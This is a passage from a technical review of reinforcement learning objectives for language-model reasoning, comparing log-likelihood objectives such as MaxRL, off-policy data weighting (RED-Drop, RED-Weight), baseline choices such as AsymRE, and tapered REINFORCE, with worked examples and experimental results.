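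The choice matters more when prompts compete. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, considers a class of problems that the model cannot yet tell apart, where the answer is A for 70% of them and B for the other 30%. The model must therefore answer A with the same probability q on every problem. Its mean success rate is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1, so maximising p removes answer B altogether. The arcsine and the log-odds also lead to q = 1. With log p, the best value is q = 0.7, so the model can still sample B if it later learns to distinguish the two kinds of problem. By the same calculation, the rule that drops only surplus failures leads to q ≈ 0.88. Fan proves that, with three or more possible answers, the logarithm is the only objective depending on p alone that always recovers the true proportions.

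*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) also suggests that such competition is common. It models training as shifting probability among solution strategies that many prompts share. In this model, once the strategies specialise, every update that raises the mean success rate must lower the success rate on some prompt. Prompt weights can then influence which prompts' success rates fall.

The fullest case for log p comes from Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, who call their method MaxRL. They start from an analogy with supervised learning, where classifiers usually maximise the log-probability of the correct label. A language model with a right-or-wrong grader also has a probability of being correct. In their view, engineers maximise that probability and not its logarithm only because they cannot differentiate through the sampling of text. The two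 objectives are related by a series:

∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term. Averaging over the correct responses in a group of K gives an unbiased estimate of the first K terms, so a larger group improves the objective by including more terms, and also reduces noise. The version used in practice divides each advantage by the group's mean reward and skips groups with no correct responses, which gives the first K − 1 terms.

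The approximation is worst on the hardest prompts, where the factor 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ is smallest. *SERA* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing how many responses each prompt receives. A rare answer can almost disappear at the optimum. In one of Fan's examples, the true proportions are 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%, but the optimum for MaxRL with groups of eight is about 73%, 1% and 26%.

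The likelihood argument has two weaknesses. Davis and Recht point out that log p is not naturally a maximum-likelihood objective when a prompt has several correct responses, as reasoning problems nearly always do. Sun and colleagues add that the classical guarantees for maximum likelihood assume a fixed source of data, but here the data change with the policy. They conclude that no objective is preferable without a specific design goal.

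MaxRL does better in experiments than these objections might suggest, at least when the goal is to solve a problem within several attempts. Tajwar and colleagues trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and tested them on four mathematics benchmarks. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts, and in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark it improved pass@k over both GRPO and the untrained model. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern. Averaged over five benchmarks, their smaller model solved 16.1% of problems in one attempt after GRPO and 16.9% after MaxRL. With 64 attempts, the figures were 32.6% and 37.7%, compared with 33.8% before training. Their own method, which weights a prompt by how its success rate ranks among recent prompts, did slightly better than MaxRL on both measures.

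MaxRL is defined only for right-or-wrong rewards. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends it to graded rewards between 0 and 1 by averaging, over all thresholds, the log-probability that the reward exceeds the threshold. In the three-response example with fresh data, this changes the logits by −0.300, +0.086 and +0.214, so the best response gains most even though it is the rarest.

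Heckel and colleagues tested slopes that correspond closely to the balanced rules. Their "Uniform" weight is 1/(p(1 − p)), the slope of a fully balanced group. Their "Plateau" weight is 1/(2p(1 − p)) when p is below one half and GRPO's slope above that. This matches the slope GRPO would have in large groups after dropping surplus failures and recomputing the mean and standard deviation. A 3-billion-parameter model that initially solved arithmetic puzzles 2.5% of the time reached about 80% with Plateau and about 74% with Uniform or GRPO. Part of Plateau's gain came from penalising responses in groups with no successes, which a balancing rule would discard. Without that penalty, Plateau did worse and was less stable, but it still beat GRPO.

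The advantage disappeared when training started from a model that was already competent. On a standard set of mathematics problems, where the initial success rate was 38%, all the weightings they compared ended between 53% and 56%. Their theory gives a possible reason. For a single prompt and a fixed total weight, training with GRPO's slope reaches a target success rate in the fewest updates. The slope that minimises the number of responses sampled while successes are rare is instead proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)), which on hard prompts is close to 1/p, the slope of a logarithmic objective. A logarithmic objective is therefore most attractive early in training, when correct responses are scarce.

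## Does theory justify dropping and reweighting off-policy samples?

Davis and Recht's result applies only to fresh responses, and importance weights, the exact correction for old ones, are too noisy to use on whole responses. An engineer who drops failures from stale data can therefore rely on neither. Yao and colleagues instead derive group-relative REINFORCE without assuming anything about where the responses came from, and show that the derivation still works when responses have unequal weights, including zero. They claim that this theoretically justifies data-weighting rules that had looked like heuristics. The algebra is correct, but it works equally well for harmful and helpful weights, so it justifies less than they claim.

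### Deriving the update without on-policy data

The derivation begins with an intermediate goal, which is to improve on the current policy π_t without moving far from it. For one prompt, this means finding the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_t).

The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log[π(y)/π_t(y)] over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number τ controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving π away from π_t.

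**Step 1: a condition on pairs.** A well-known formula gives the solution:

π\*(y) = π_t(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example, with a uniform current policy and τ = 1, this target gives the worst, second-best and best responses probabilities of about 0.17, 0.37 and 0.46. The best response comes out ahead even though the behaviour policy seldom produced it, because the behaviour policy does not appear in the formula.

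Nobody can compute Z for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it cancels when we divide the formula for one response by the formula for another. Taking logarithms then gives, for any two responses,

r₁ − τ log[π\*(y₁)/π_t(y₁)] = r₂ − τ log[π\*(y₂)/π_t(y₂)].

So if one response has a higher reward than another, the optimal policy must have raised its log-probability by more, and the two changes must differ by the reward gap divided by τ.

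**Step 2: a loss.** Write aᵢ for the quantity on either side of that equation, evaluated for response i under whatever policy is being trained. A policy that satisfies the condition gives every response the same a. The natural loss therefore penalises differences:

L = 1/(K²(1 + τ)²) · Σ (aᵢ − aⱼ)², summed over all pairs i < j.

The factor (1 + τ)² only keeps the loss on a sensible scale. With unlimited samples that cover the possible responses well enough, π\* is the only policy that minimises the loss.

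**Step 3: one gradient step.** Training starts at π = π_t, where every log-ratio is zero and aᵢ is simply rᵢ. The gradient for one pair is then

∇(aᵢ − aⱼ)² = −2τ (rᵢ − rⱼ) (∇ log π(yᵢ) − ∇ log π(yⱼ)).

A step downhill pushes up the better response of the pair and pushes down the worse one, in proportion to the reward gap. Response i is paired with every other response in the group, so its total coefficient is proportional to Σⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ) = K(rᵢ − r̄). The whole step is

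2τ/(1 + τ)² · (1/K) Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ),

which is group-relative REINFORCE multiplied by a constant.

In the earlier group of eight responses, two are correct, so twelve pairs contain one success and one failure. The other pairs contribute nothing. Each success belongs to six of the twelve pairs, so its advantage is 6/8, or 0.75. Each failure belongs to two, so its advantage is −2/8, or −0.25. Here, subtracting the group mean follows from comparing every response with every other, whereas in on-policy theory it is an optional way to reduce noise.

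None of the three steps averages over responses from the current policy, so the responses could come from an older version of the model or from a different model. Yao and colleagues extend the argument to agents that act over several turns by replacing the response with the whole trajectory. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratios.

Stopping after one step means that τ affects only the size of the update, not its direction. Yao and colleagues describe a larger τ as equivalent to a smaller learning rate, but this is true only above τ = 1. The constant peaks at 0.5 when τ = 1 and is about 0.17 at both τ = 0.1 and τ = 10. The penalty meant to keep the policy close to π_t has zero value and zero slope at the starting point, so it never pulls the policy back.

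### Weighting the pairs

Some pairs may be more informative than others, and the loss can reflect this by multiplying each squared difference by a non-negative weight wᵢⱼ. The simplest choice gives each response its own weight and sets wᵢⱼ = wᵢwⱼ. Response i then collects

Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ) = W · wᵢ (rᵢ − r̄_w),

where W is the sum of the weights and r̄_w = Σ wⱼrⱼ / W is the weighted mean reward. The update becomes

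g = W · (1/K) Σ wᵢ (rᵢ − r̄_w) ∇ log π(yᵢ).

The weights enter twice, once as multipliers and once in the baseline.

The coefficients in this update always sum to zero, as they do for any symmetric pair weights, because each pair contributes equal and opposite amounts to its two members. In the notation of the three-response example, C = 0, and with a tabular policy the update exerts no general push on responses outside the batch. Case (b) in that example, which drops the worst response and recomputes the mean, is therefore an instance of the weighted update. Case (a) is also an instance, because importance weights are one possible choice of wᵢ. Case (c), which kept the old mean, is not.

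### RED-Drop and RED-Weight

Yao and colleagues build two methods on this update and call the family RED, short for REINFORCE with data weighting.

RED-Drop is the rule met earlier that randomly drops surplus failures and recomputes the mean. The developers of Kimi-Researcher, a research agent, had already recommended discarding some failures, on the grounds that pushing down wrong responses risks collapsing the policy's entropy. To obtain RED-Drop from the weighted update, set wᵢ = √K/|S| for the responses in the kept set S and zero for the rest. The constants then cancel, leaving

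g = (1/|S|) Σ (rᵢ − r̄_S) ∇ log π(yᵢ), summed over the kept responses.

In the group of eight, RED-Drop keeps both successes and two of the six failures. The table gives the coefficients, already divided by the number of responses.

| | All eight responses | After RED-Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Each success | +0.094 | +0.125 |
| Each kept failure | −0.031 | −0.125 |
| Each dropped failure | −0.031 | 0 |
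| All successes together | +0.188 | +0.25 |
| All failures together | −0.188 | −0.25 |

Dropping four of the six failures increases the total push against failures by a third. That push now falls on only two responses, so each kept failure receives four times its former push.

Each failure survives the random choice one time in three, so its average coefficient is −0.042, which is 4/3 of the original −0.031. Each success also gets 4/3 of its original coefficient. On average, RED-Drop therefore multiplies this group's update by 4/3 without changing its direction. With m successes and n failures, and m below n, the factor is K²/(4mn), or about 2.3 for one success in eight. The earlier argument reached the same conclusion for fresh data, but this one requires only that the grader mark responses right or wrong, so it holds whichever model wrote them.

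Yao and colleagues present data weighting as a way to steer the direction of the update. With right-or-wrong rewards, however, RED-Drop changes the direction of the update within a prompt only by chance, though it can change the direction of the combined update over many prompts.

RED-Weight keeps every response and multiplies each one's term by wᵢ = exp(Aᵢ/T), where Aᵢ is the response's advantage. The temperature T controls how sharply the weights favour good responses, and the experiments fix it at 1. The baseline stays at the unweighted mean r̄, so RED-Weight does not fit the weighted update as it stands. Adding and subtracting r̄_w splits its coefficients into two parts:

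wᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) = wᵢ (rᵢ − r̄_w) + (r̄_w − r̄) wᵢ.

The first part is the weighted update, up to a constant. The second part is positive for every response, because weights that rise with reward make r̄_w larger than r̄. It trains the model to imitate all the sampled responses, especially the better ones. Yao and colleagues interpret it as regularisation toward the sampled data, similar to the effect they find in the asymmetric method of Arnal and colleagues, but stronger for high-reward responses.

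In the group of eight, the weights are e^0.75 ≈ 2.12 for a success and e^−0.25 ≈ 0.78 for a failure, and the weighted mean is 0.475. Before division by K, a success has a coefficient of 1.11 from the first part and 0.48 from the second part, the imitation term, for a total of 1.59. A failure has −0.37 and +0.18, for a total of −0.19, so the imitation term cancels nearly half of the penalty on failures. A success counts about eight times as much as a failure, versus three times in the unweighted update.

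The same split explains case (c) of the three-response example. Dropping the worst response but keeping the old mean is equivalent to dropping it, recomputing the mean, and adding imitation of the two remaining responses with strength 0.829 − 0.58 ≈ 0.25. The policy settled on a mixture because of this added imitation.

RED-Weight also produces a mixture in that example. At T = 1, the coefficients are −0.097, +0.164 and +0.064, and repeated updates end with 88% of the probability on the second-best response and 12% on the best. This is only slightly better than training on the untreated data, which eliminates the best response entirely. The best response has the largest coefficient only if T is below about 0.17. At that temperature, a correct response to an ordinary right-or-wrong problem would get about 360 times the weight of a wrong one.

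Weights that sharp cause a problem of their own when samples are few. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (Sakhi, Arzhantsev et al., 2026) analyses pure imitation with exponential weights. With unlimited samples, this method produces the behaviour policy reweighted by exp(r/T), which has the same form as the target π\* but a different starting policy. With only a handful of samples, the policy concentrates on the few high-reward responses among them, and its entropy collapses. RED-Weight at T = 1 is milder, since its weights for right and wrong answers differ only by a factor of e.

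### The experiments

Yao and colleagues tested the two rules on mathematics problems with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training problems | Model | Group size | Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 8 | RED-Drop, RED-Weight, clipped REINFORCE | Similar performance, on-policy and off-policy |
| Guru-Math (about 54,000 varied problems) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16 | RED-Weight, GRPO | Higher reward for RED-Weight at a similar KL distance from the initial model |
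| MATH (harder problems in algebra, geometry and other fields) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16 | RED-Weight, GRPO, clipped REINFORCE | Higher reward for RED-Weight at a lower KL distance, with steadier entropy and response length |

If the generator receives new weights every m steps and generation runs n batches ahead, staleness cycles from n to n + m − 1. The paper's off-policy tests on GSM8K included an update interval (m) of 20, which gives staleness between 0 and 19, and an offset (n) of 10, which keeps staleness at 10. The clipped REINFORCE in the table uses a much wider clipping range than usual and no importance weights. It was already strong in the paper's clipping tests, so matching it on GSM8K is a respectable result.

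The MATH result is the most informative of the three. A method can often gain training reward by moving further from the initial model, but RED-Weight got more reward while moving less, roughly as one would expect from an update with a built-in imitation term. The result is weaker evidence for the derivation, since one might expect imitating good answers to help even without knowing about pairwise losses.

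Most of the results are training curves, which show reward rising and how the methods rank during a run, but don't establish where the policies would end up. In the three-response example, reward rose for 13 steps before falling back. Every run used the same temperature, so the experiments also don't show how much RED-Weight depends on it.

The evidence for RED-Drop comes only from GSM8K. Plain REINFORCE collapsed in off-policy runs with the same model and dataset. Neither method uses clipping, and with a strictly right-or-wrong grader, RED-Drop's average update on each prompt is a positive multiple of REINFORCE's. If RED-Drop is more stable, the reason would have to be the new balance between prompts, the added noise, or the way the optimiser responds to them. Keeping every sample in the group and scaling each prompt's update by K²/(4mn) would separate the effect of the new balance from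 the other two.

### Harmful weights satisfy the derivation too

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that RED-Drop is not an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient even on fresh data, but say it is "still well justified" by their off-policy interpretation. But that derivation requires only that the weights be non-negative. In the three-response example, it therefore allows both dropping the worst response (case b) and dropping the best one (case d), though only the first leads the policy to the best response. It also allows the original update that failed, in which every weight equals 1.

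The derivation shows that, in a tabular policy, no choice of pair weights can lower the logit of the highest-reward response in the batch or raise the logit of the lowest. This rules out what happened to the best response in case (c). But the guarantee covers only the responses that remain after dropping, and it doesn't determine which of two good responses gains more. An engineer needs other information to choose weights, such as how over-represented each response is in the data or which rewards are trustworthy.

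Yao and colleagues acknowledge this. The three-response example comes from their paper, where they write that convergence from arbitrary data would be "too good to be true" and name two places where the argument can fail.

One is coverage. The loss in step 2 identifies the right policy only when the samples cover the possible responses, and a group of 8 or 16 is a tiny sample of the texts a language model could write. A response missing from the group is in no pair, so no weighting can compare it with the others. *REBEL (2024)*, which introduced a closely related method, assumes a coverage condition in its analysis.

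The other is the single gradient step. REINFORCE takes one step toward π\* and then replaces π_t with the new policy, which creates a new target before the policy has come close to the old one. Even if the step points roughly toward the target, and the target lies roughly in the direction of the best policy, the step may point away from the best policy, because two acute angles can add up to an obtuse one.

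The three-response example separates these two problems because its data are unlimited and cover all three responses. The exact target favours the best response, yet the first step still favours the second-best. Suppose training continues to reduce the same loss with the same target, τ = 1 and the same step size as before. The second-best response soon approaches its target level and stops rising, while the best response keeps rising and overtakes it on the eighth step. Learning therefore ends on the best response if training replaces the target every eight steps, but on the second-best if it replaces the target every seven steps or fewer.

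The number eight depends on τ. With τ = 0.1 and a first step of the same size, the best response needs 80 steps to get ahead. A strong penalty brings the target closer, so a few steps can nearly reach it. Replacing the target repeatedly still allows the policy to move as far as necessary.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove a result of the same kind in much greater generality, and for fresh data. They first construct a case where ordinary REINFORCE does badly, even though there is only one prompt, the policy is tabular, the gradients are exact, and the initial model gives the best responses a probability of at least one in six. Expected reward rises at every step of the first phase, but the probability of the best response becomes exponentially small, and REINFORCE then needs exponentially many steps to recover. A KL penalty toward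 the initial model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to permit the optimal policy is too weak to stop that probability from shrinking first.

To fix this, they solve each KL-regularised problem approximately, make the result the new reference policy, and repeat. In a simulation with 100 gradient steps per reference, the best response kept gaining probability and training converged faster than REINFORCE. Huang and colleagues prove that several such methods, including one that minimises a pairwise squared loss on fresh responses, reach near-optimal policies. The number of samples and steps needed depends on how often the initial model produces optimal responses. The proofs cover models that learn only a final layer on top of fixed features, a much simpler setting than training a whole language model. They still support the objective in step 1, but in them the benefit comes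 from keeping one target long enough to approach it, which REINFORCE does not do.

### Solving the loss, or regularising the step

Other methods do minimise the pairwise loss. *REBEL* solves a sequence of such regression problems, each on newly collected data. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes training with Contrastive Policy Gradient, whose loss accepts responses "of arbitrary origin". According to the report, this method estimates the optimum of a KL-regularised objective even from a fixed dataset. On fresh data it reduces to REINFORCE with each response compared to the mean of the others. Its target doesn't move because its reference policy stays fixed, but that target is the best policy near the reference rather than the best overall.

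Stopping after one step also has a practical advantage. A training system splits a large batch into small pieces to fit in memory, and a loss over pairs requires both responses in a pair to be in the same piece. Yao and colleagues point out that this increases memory use and complicates the software. The single step can be written as a sum over individual responses, which existing systems handle efficiently.

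To address the weaknesses of that step, they suggest combining regularisation and weighting in one algorithm, noting that the two are "not mutually exclusive". Regularisation, through clipping or an added penalty, keeps the policy from drifting too far on poor data, and weighting improves the direction in which it moves. The combination is sensible because the two remedies address different problems, but their experiments with the RED methods hardly test it. RED-Drop uses weighting without explicit regularisation, and RED-Weight gets its regularisation as a side effect, with a strength they did not set separately.

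They do not prove that the policy improves or converges, and they leave it to later work to find conditions on the data that would guarantee either. Their analysis assumes several responses per prompt and one reward for each complete response or trajectory. The experiments use only data from older versions of the same model, although the derivation also allows responses written by an expert or a stronger model.

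Sakhi and colleagues provide some evidence on the regularisation half. They study a squared loss that treats each response separately and pulls the policy toward the behaviour policy:

(β log[π(y)/μ(y)] − A)².

Here, adding the same constant to every reward changes the target policy, unlike in a loss over pairs, where only reward differences matter. Sakhi and colleagues show that OAPL, an existing method of this type, uses a baseline that can make the target more extreme than the policy given by the exponential formula in step 1. Using r − r̄ + β as the advantage instead makes the target more conservative, and very high advantages no longer raise a response's probability exponentially.

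They compared the two baselines on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model and groups of four. With data 32 updates old, their version remained stable for β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, while OAPL lost entropy and reward when β was small. Their version also reached higher reward than OAPL when the data were up to 256 updates old. The two versions differed only in the number subtracted from the reward, and neither dropped any responses or used importance weights.

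## How much should a model learn from another model's failures?

The baseline controls how much the model learns from failures. If the grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a baseline of 0 gives wrong responses no weight, so training only imitates the correct ones. With a baseline of 1, training only penalises mistakes. The choice matters when the responses come from an older or different model, because heavily penalising that model's failures can destroy the policy.

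### Why stored failures are dangerous

When a policy trains on fresh samples, it produces a wrong response less often as that response becomes less likely, so the penalties become rarer and stop once the policy no longer produces it. A wrong response in stored data stays there however unlikely it becomes, and every pass over the data lowers its probability again.

The gradient also doesn't weaken as a wrong response becomes less likely. In a tabular policy, the gradient of log π(y) with respect to y's own logit is 1 − π(y). For a correct response with probability 0.999, this is only 0.001, so learning from a success slows down as the success becomes likely. For a wrong response with probability 0.001, it is still 0.999.

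Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, describe the same problem in terms of the loss. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, training on stored responses minimises

−Σ₊ μ(y) log π(y) + Σ₋ μ(y) log π(y),

where the first sum runs over correct responses and the second over wrong ones. The first part has a minimum, which the policy reaches by matching the behaviour policy's proportions among correct responses. The second part has no lower bound, because log π(y) goes to minus infinity as π(y) goes to zero. One stored failure is enough to make the whole loss unbounded.

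In a tabular policy this does little harm. The worst response in the three-response example loses 0.174 from its logit at every step, indefinitely, and its probability gets closer to zero. A language model can lower that logit only by changing parameters that it also uses for other text, and those changes never stop.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ASymPO*, trained three models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters asynchronously on mathematics, using the group mean as the baseline and no importance weights or clipping. All three models collapsed. In the run whose curve they show, reward rose high and then fell almost to zero. Multiplying the advantages of failures by 0.2 prevented the collapse in all three models, and their average accuracy on six benchmarks ended at most 1.2 points below GRPO's. They describe a factor of zero, which removes failures entirely, as weak, but give no figures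 for it.

Their second method divides each response's advantage by its current average negative log-probability per token. If a stale failure becomes so unlikely that this average rises from 0.5 to 5, its weight in the update falls to a tenth. This method also prevented collapse, and neither it nor the fixed factor was better on all three models. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to an imbalance in the value of the loss, because unlikely failures contribute large terms. But the update depends on the loss's gradient, and the advantages that multiply the gradients already sum to zero. A simpler explanation for why both methods prevent collapse is that they give old failures less weight.

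### The baseline as attraction and repulsion

For general rewards and a baseline b, Le Roux and colleagues rewrite the loss as

constant + R₊ · KL(μ₊ ‖ π) − R₋ · KL(μ₋ ‖ π) − b · KL(μ ‖ π).

Here μ₊ is the behaviour policy restricted to responses with positive rewards and reweighted by those rewards, and R₊ is the sum of μ(y)r(y) over those responses. The distribution μ₋ and the sum R₋ are defined the same way for responses with negative rewards, using the rewards' absolute values. The first KL term pulls the policy toward the good responses, and the second pushes it away from the bad ones.

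The last term comes from the baseline, which contributes b Σ μ(y) log π(y) to the loss. Apart from a constant, this equals −b · KL(μ ‖ π). A negative baseline therefore pulls the policy toward the behaviour policy as a whole, and a positive baseline pushes it away. When the two policies are equal, this term has zero gradient, so the baseline has no effect, as before.

The total attraction minus the total repulsion is R₊ − R₋ − b. Since R₊ − R₋ is the mean reward of the data, attraction and repulsion are equal when the baseline b is that mean, which is the usual choice in group-relative methods.

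### Lowering the baseline

Arnal and colleagues study what happens on either side of this balance point. Their method, Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE), is plain REINFORCE on old data with an adjustable baseline and no importance weights. Writing m for the mean reward of the data, a tabular policy's logits change at each step by

Δz(y) = μ(y)(r(y) − b) − (m − b) π(y).

This is the earlier formula with C = m − b. The outcome depends on the sign of C.

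When the baseline is below the mean, C is positive, and the second part holds a response back more strongly as it becomes more likely. The policy settles when the logits of all surviving responses rise at the same rate t. Solving for π(y) gives the limit

π\*(y) = max(0, μ(y)(r(y) − b) − t) / (m − b),

where t makes the probabilities sum to one. The starting policy has no effect on this limit, and several responses can survive.

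At the mean, the second part is zero and one response ends up with all the probability, as the second-best does in the untreated three-response example. Above the mean, C is negative, so the second part favors responses that are already likely, and the outcome depends on the starting policy. Arnal and colleagues call the change at the mean a phase transition because the support of the limit policy suddenly shrinks, usually to one response.

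The analysis also covers repeated rounds, in which each round's limit policy generates the data for the next. If the baseline stays below the first round's mean reward, no round lowers expected reward, and the probability concentrates exponentially fast on responses that share a single reward. That reward is the highest available only if the baseline is below a second, lower threshold.

In the three-response example, m is 0.58 and the second threshold is 0.4.

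| Baseline | Worst, second-best and best after one round | Expected reward | Best response becomes the most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 19%, 68%, 13% | 0.67 | In round 18 |
| 0 | 0%, 83%, 17% | 0.83 | In round 9 |
| 0.3 | 0%, 91%, 9% | 0.82 | In round 8 |
| 0.4 to 0.58 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.80 | Never |

With a baseline of 0, each round multiplies each response's probability by its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The second-best response starts six times as likely as the best, and this ratio shrinks by a fifth every round. It is 1.007 after eight rounds and 0.81 after nine, so the best response becomes the more likely of the two in the ninth round.

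A very low baseline is safe but makes learning slow. If no reward in the data is below the baseline, one round raises expected reward by the variance of the rewards divided by the difference between the mean reward and the baseline. The variance here is about 0.148, so the first round raises expected reward by 0.25 with a baseline of 0, but by only 0.09 with a baseline of −1.

The guarantee of improvement also doesn't prevent the model from permanently losing the best response. With a baseline of 0.5, this happens in the first round, even though expected reward rises from 0.58 to 0.8, as the theorem guarantees. To find the second threshold, an engineer would need to know the rewards and frequencies of rare responses, which they can rarely learn from a small sample.

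Baselines above the mean give misleadingly good results. Starting from a uniform policy, training with any baseline above 0.76 ends on the best response, but only because that response is also the rarest. A high baseline penalises nearly everything in the data, and common responses are penalised most often. If the worst and best responses swapped frequencies, training with a baseline of 2 would end on the worst one. In a language model, the texts that are never penalised are those missing from the data, and most of those are nonsense.

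Arnal and colleagues first tested the theory on 100 possible actions with random rewards between 0 and 1, where the behaviour policy's mean reward was about 0.54. After one round, the trained policy kept many actions if the baseline was below that mean, but only one if the baseline was at or above it. No baseline gave an expected reward above about 0.89 after a single round, although the best action's reward was 0.999. Over 40 rounds, baselines of 0.5 or less led to higher final rewards than baselines of 0.525 and 0.54. With baselines at or above the mean, the policy never moved away from the action it settled on in the first round.

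They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH, with eight responses per problem and rewards of +1 and −1. They updated the behaviour policy's weights every 250 steps. The baseline was the group's mean reward plus an offset between −0.5 and 0.3. Among negative offsets, training accuracy tended to improve as the offset approached zero, and test accuracy improved less clearly. With an offset of zero, the Llama model collapsed at the end of the run, and positive offsets caused earlier collapses. In a separate test, all seven Llama runs with an offset of zero collapsed, while an offset of −0.1 made training more stable. The Qwen results support these conclusions.

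The theorem explains only part of this. With right-or-wrong rewards, a tabular policy trained at the mean ends up giving only the most common correct response to each problem, so it loses diversity but would have perfect training accuracy. The language models' training accuracy, however, collapsed. Arnal and colleagues attribute the collapse to the loss of diversity, which a model needs to handle many problems. It is at least as plausible that the endless push against stored failures caused the collapse by changing parameters that other responses also depend on.

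Yao and colleagues interpret the lower baseline as regularisation. Reducing it from r̄ to r̄ − β adds −(β/K) Σ log π(yᵢ) to the REINFORCE loss. In a large group, this term is β · KL(μ ‖ π) plus a constant, so it pulls the model towards the behaviour policy. Le Roux and colleagues identified the same effect, but with the baseline measured from zero instead of from the mean reward.

This attraction makes the model imitate all sampled responses, including the wrong ones. In the earlier group of eight, where two responses are correct, β = 0.1 changes the advantages from +0.75 and −0.25 to +0.85 and −0.15. On a harder problem with one correct response in sixteen, the mean is 0.0625, so each wrong response gets an advantage of +0.0375 and becomes *more* likely. A group with no correct responses, which would produce no gradient under group-relative REINFORCE, trains the model to repeat those mistakes.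 Multiplying the failures' advantages by 0.2 never reverses their sign. In the group of eight, it has the same effect as lowering the baseline from 0.25 to 0.0625 and changing the learning rate.

A lower baseline also leaves much of the off-policy problem unsolved. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares AsymRE with GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks. AsymRE averaged 48.4% and GRPO 46.4%, but AsymRE scored lower on the three competition sets AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25. The paper's own method, which keeps a form of importance weighting, averaged 59.4%.

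### Fading out old failures

Le Roux and colleagues object that a lower baseline stabilises training by discarding information. To make the loss bounded for certain, the baseline must be as low as the lowest reward, and at that point the worst responses have no weight at all. Their alternative, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), penalises a failure fully while the policy still produces it and reduces the penalty as it becomes rare. The average update is

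Σ₊ μ(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y) + Σ₋ μ(y) · min(π(y)/μ(y), 1) · r(y) ∇ log π(y).

Successes keep their full weight. Each failure gets its importance weight, capped at 1. The cap prevents a rare, very large weight from dominating the update. The importance weight is a product over all the tokens in the response, so a small drop in each token's probability can bring the weight close to zero.

Successes don't get an importance weight because a weight would slow learning where it matters most. A correct response that the policy has almost stopped producing would have a weight near zero, so the policy could take a very long time to recover it. Le Roux and colleagues compare the options as follows.

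| Method | Weight on successes | Weight on failures | Loss bounded | Low variance | Fast learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successes | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full importance weights | π/μ | π/μ | Yes | No | No |
| Capped importance weights | π/μ, at most 1 | π/μ, at most 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| TOPR | 1 | π/μ, at most 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

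The weight on failures must be able to reach zero, because the loss is provably unbounded if that weight has any positive minimum, however small.

In the three-response example with a baseline of 0.58, only the worst response has a negative advantage. Starting from a uniform policy, its importance weight would be 1.11, which the cap reduces to 1, so TOPR's first step is the same as with the untreated data. The penalty fades as the policy stops producing the worst response, and the policy ends at 76% second-best and 24% best. Case (c), which dropped the worst response and kept the old mean, reached the same mixture without the early penalty. TOPR still favours the second-best response because it doesn't use importance weights to correct for how common each success is in the data.

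For their main experiments, Le Roux and colleagues sampled 16 responses per GSM8K problem and 32 per MATH problem from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They trained the same model in one pass over this fixed set, with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline. On GSM8K, plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs lacked a final answer in the required format. PPO made little progress because most responses soon fell outside its clipping range. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, did well but clearly worse than TOPR. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the base model's single-attempt accuracy.

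Training on successes alone was stable on both datasets but ended at substantially lower accuracy than TOPR. On GSM8K, the gain from including failures came mainly from problems that the model had rarely or never solved. Discarding failures removes most of the samples for these problems.

How much the cap matters depends on other settings. With a standard limit on the size of each gradient and about a third of the responses wrong, full importance weights performed as well as TOPR. When the researchers loosened the limit and raised the share of wrong responses to 60%, training with full weights made the model worse, increasing the share of badly formed outputs from 12% to 31%. TOPR still improved on the base model. Capping the weights of successes as well gave slightly higher peak accuracy but failed when successes were scarce.

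### Successes only or failures only

The strongest evidence for learning from failures comes from fresh data. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models on MATH, using either only correct responses or only wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of MATH test problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved within 1 or 256 attempts.

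| Training | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Both, with successes weighted by 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 |

When trained only on incorrect answers, the first model came within a point of GRPO on the first attempt and kept the untrained model's full range of solutions. Training it only on correct answers lost nearly six points at 256 attempts. The second model, with 4 billion parameters, matched GRPO when trained only on incorrect answers but gained nothing from training only on correct ones. The order at 256 attempts was similar on AIME 2025, but that test has only 30 problems, and the untrained model solved just two fewer than the model trained on incorrect answers.

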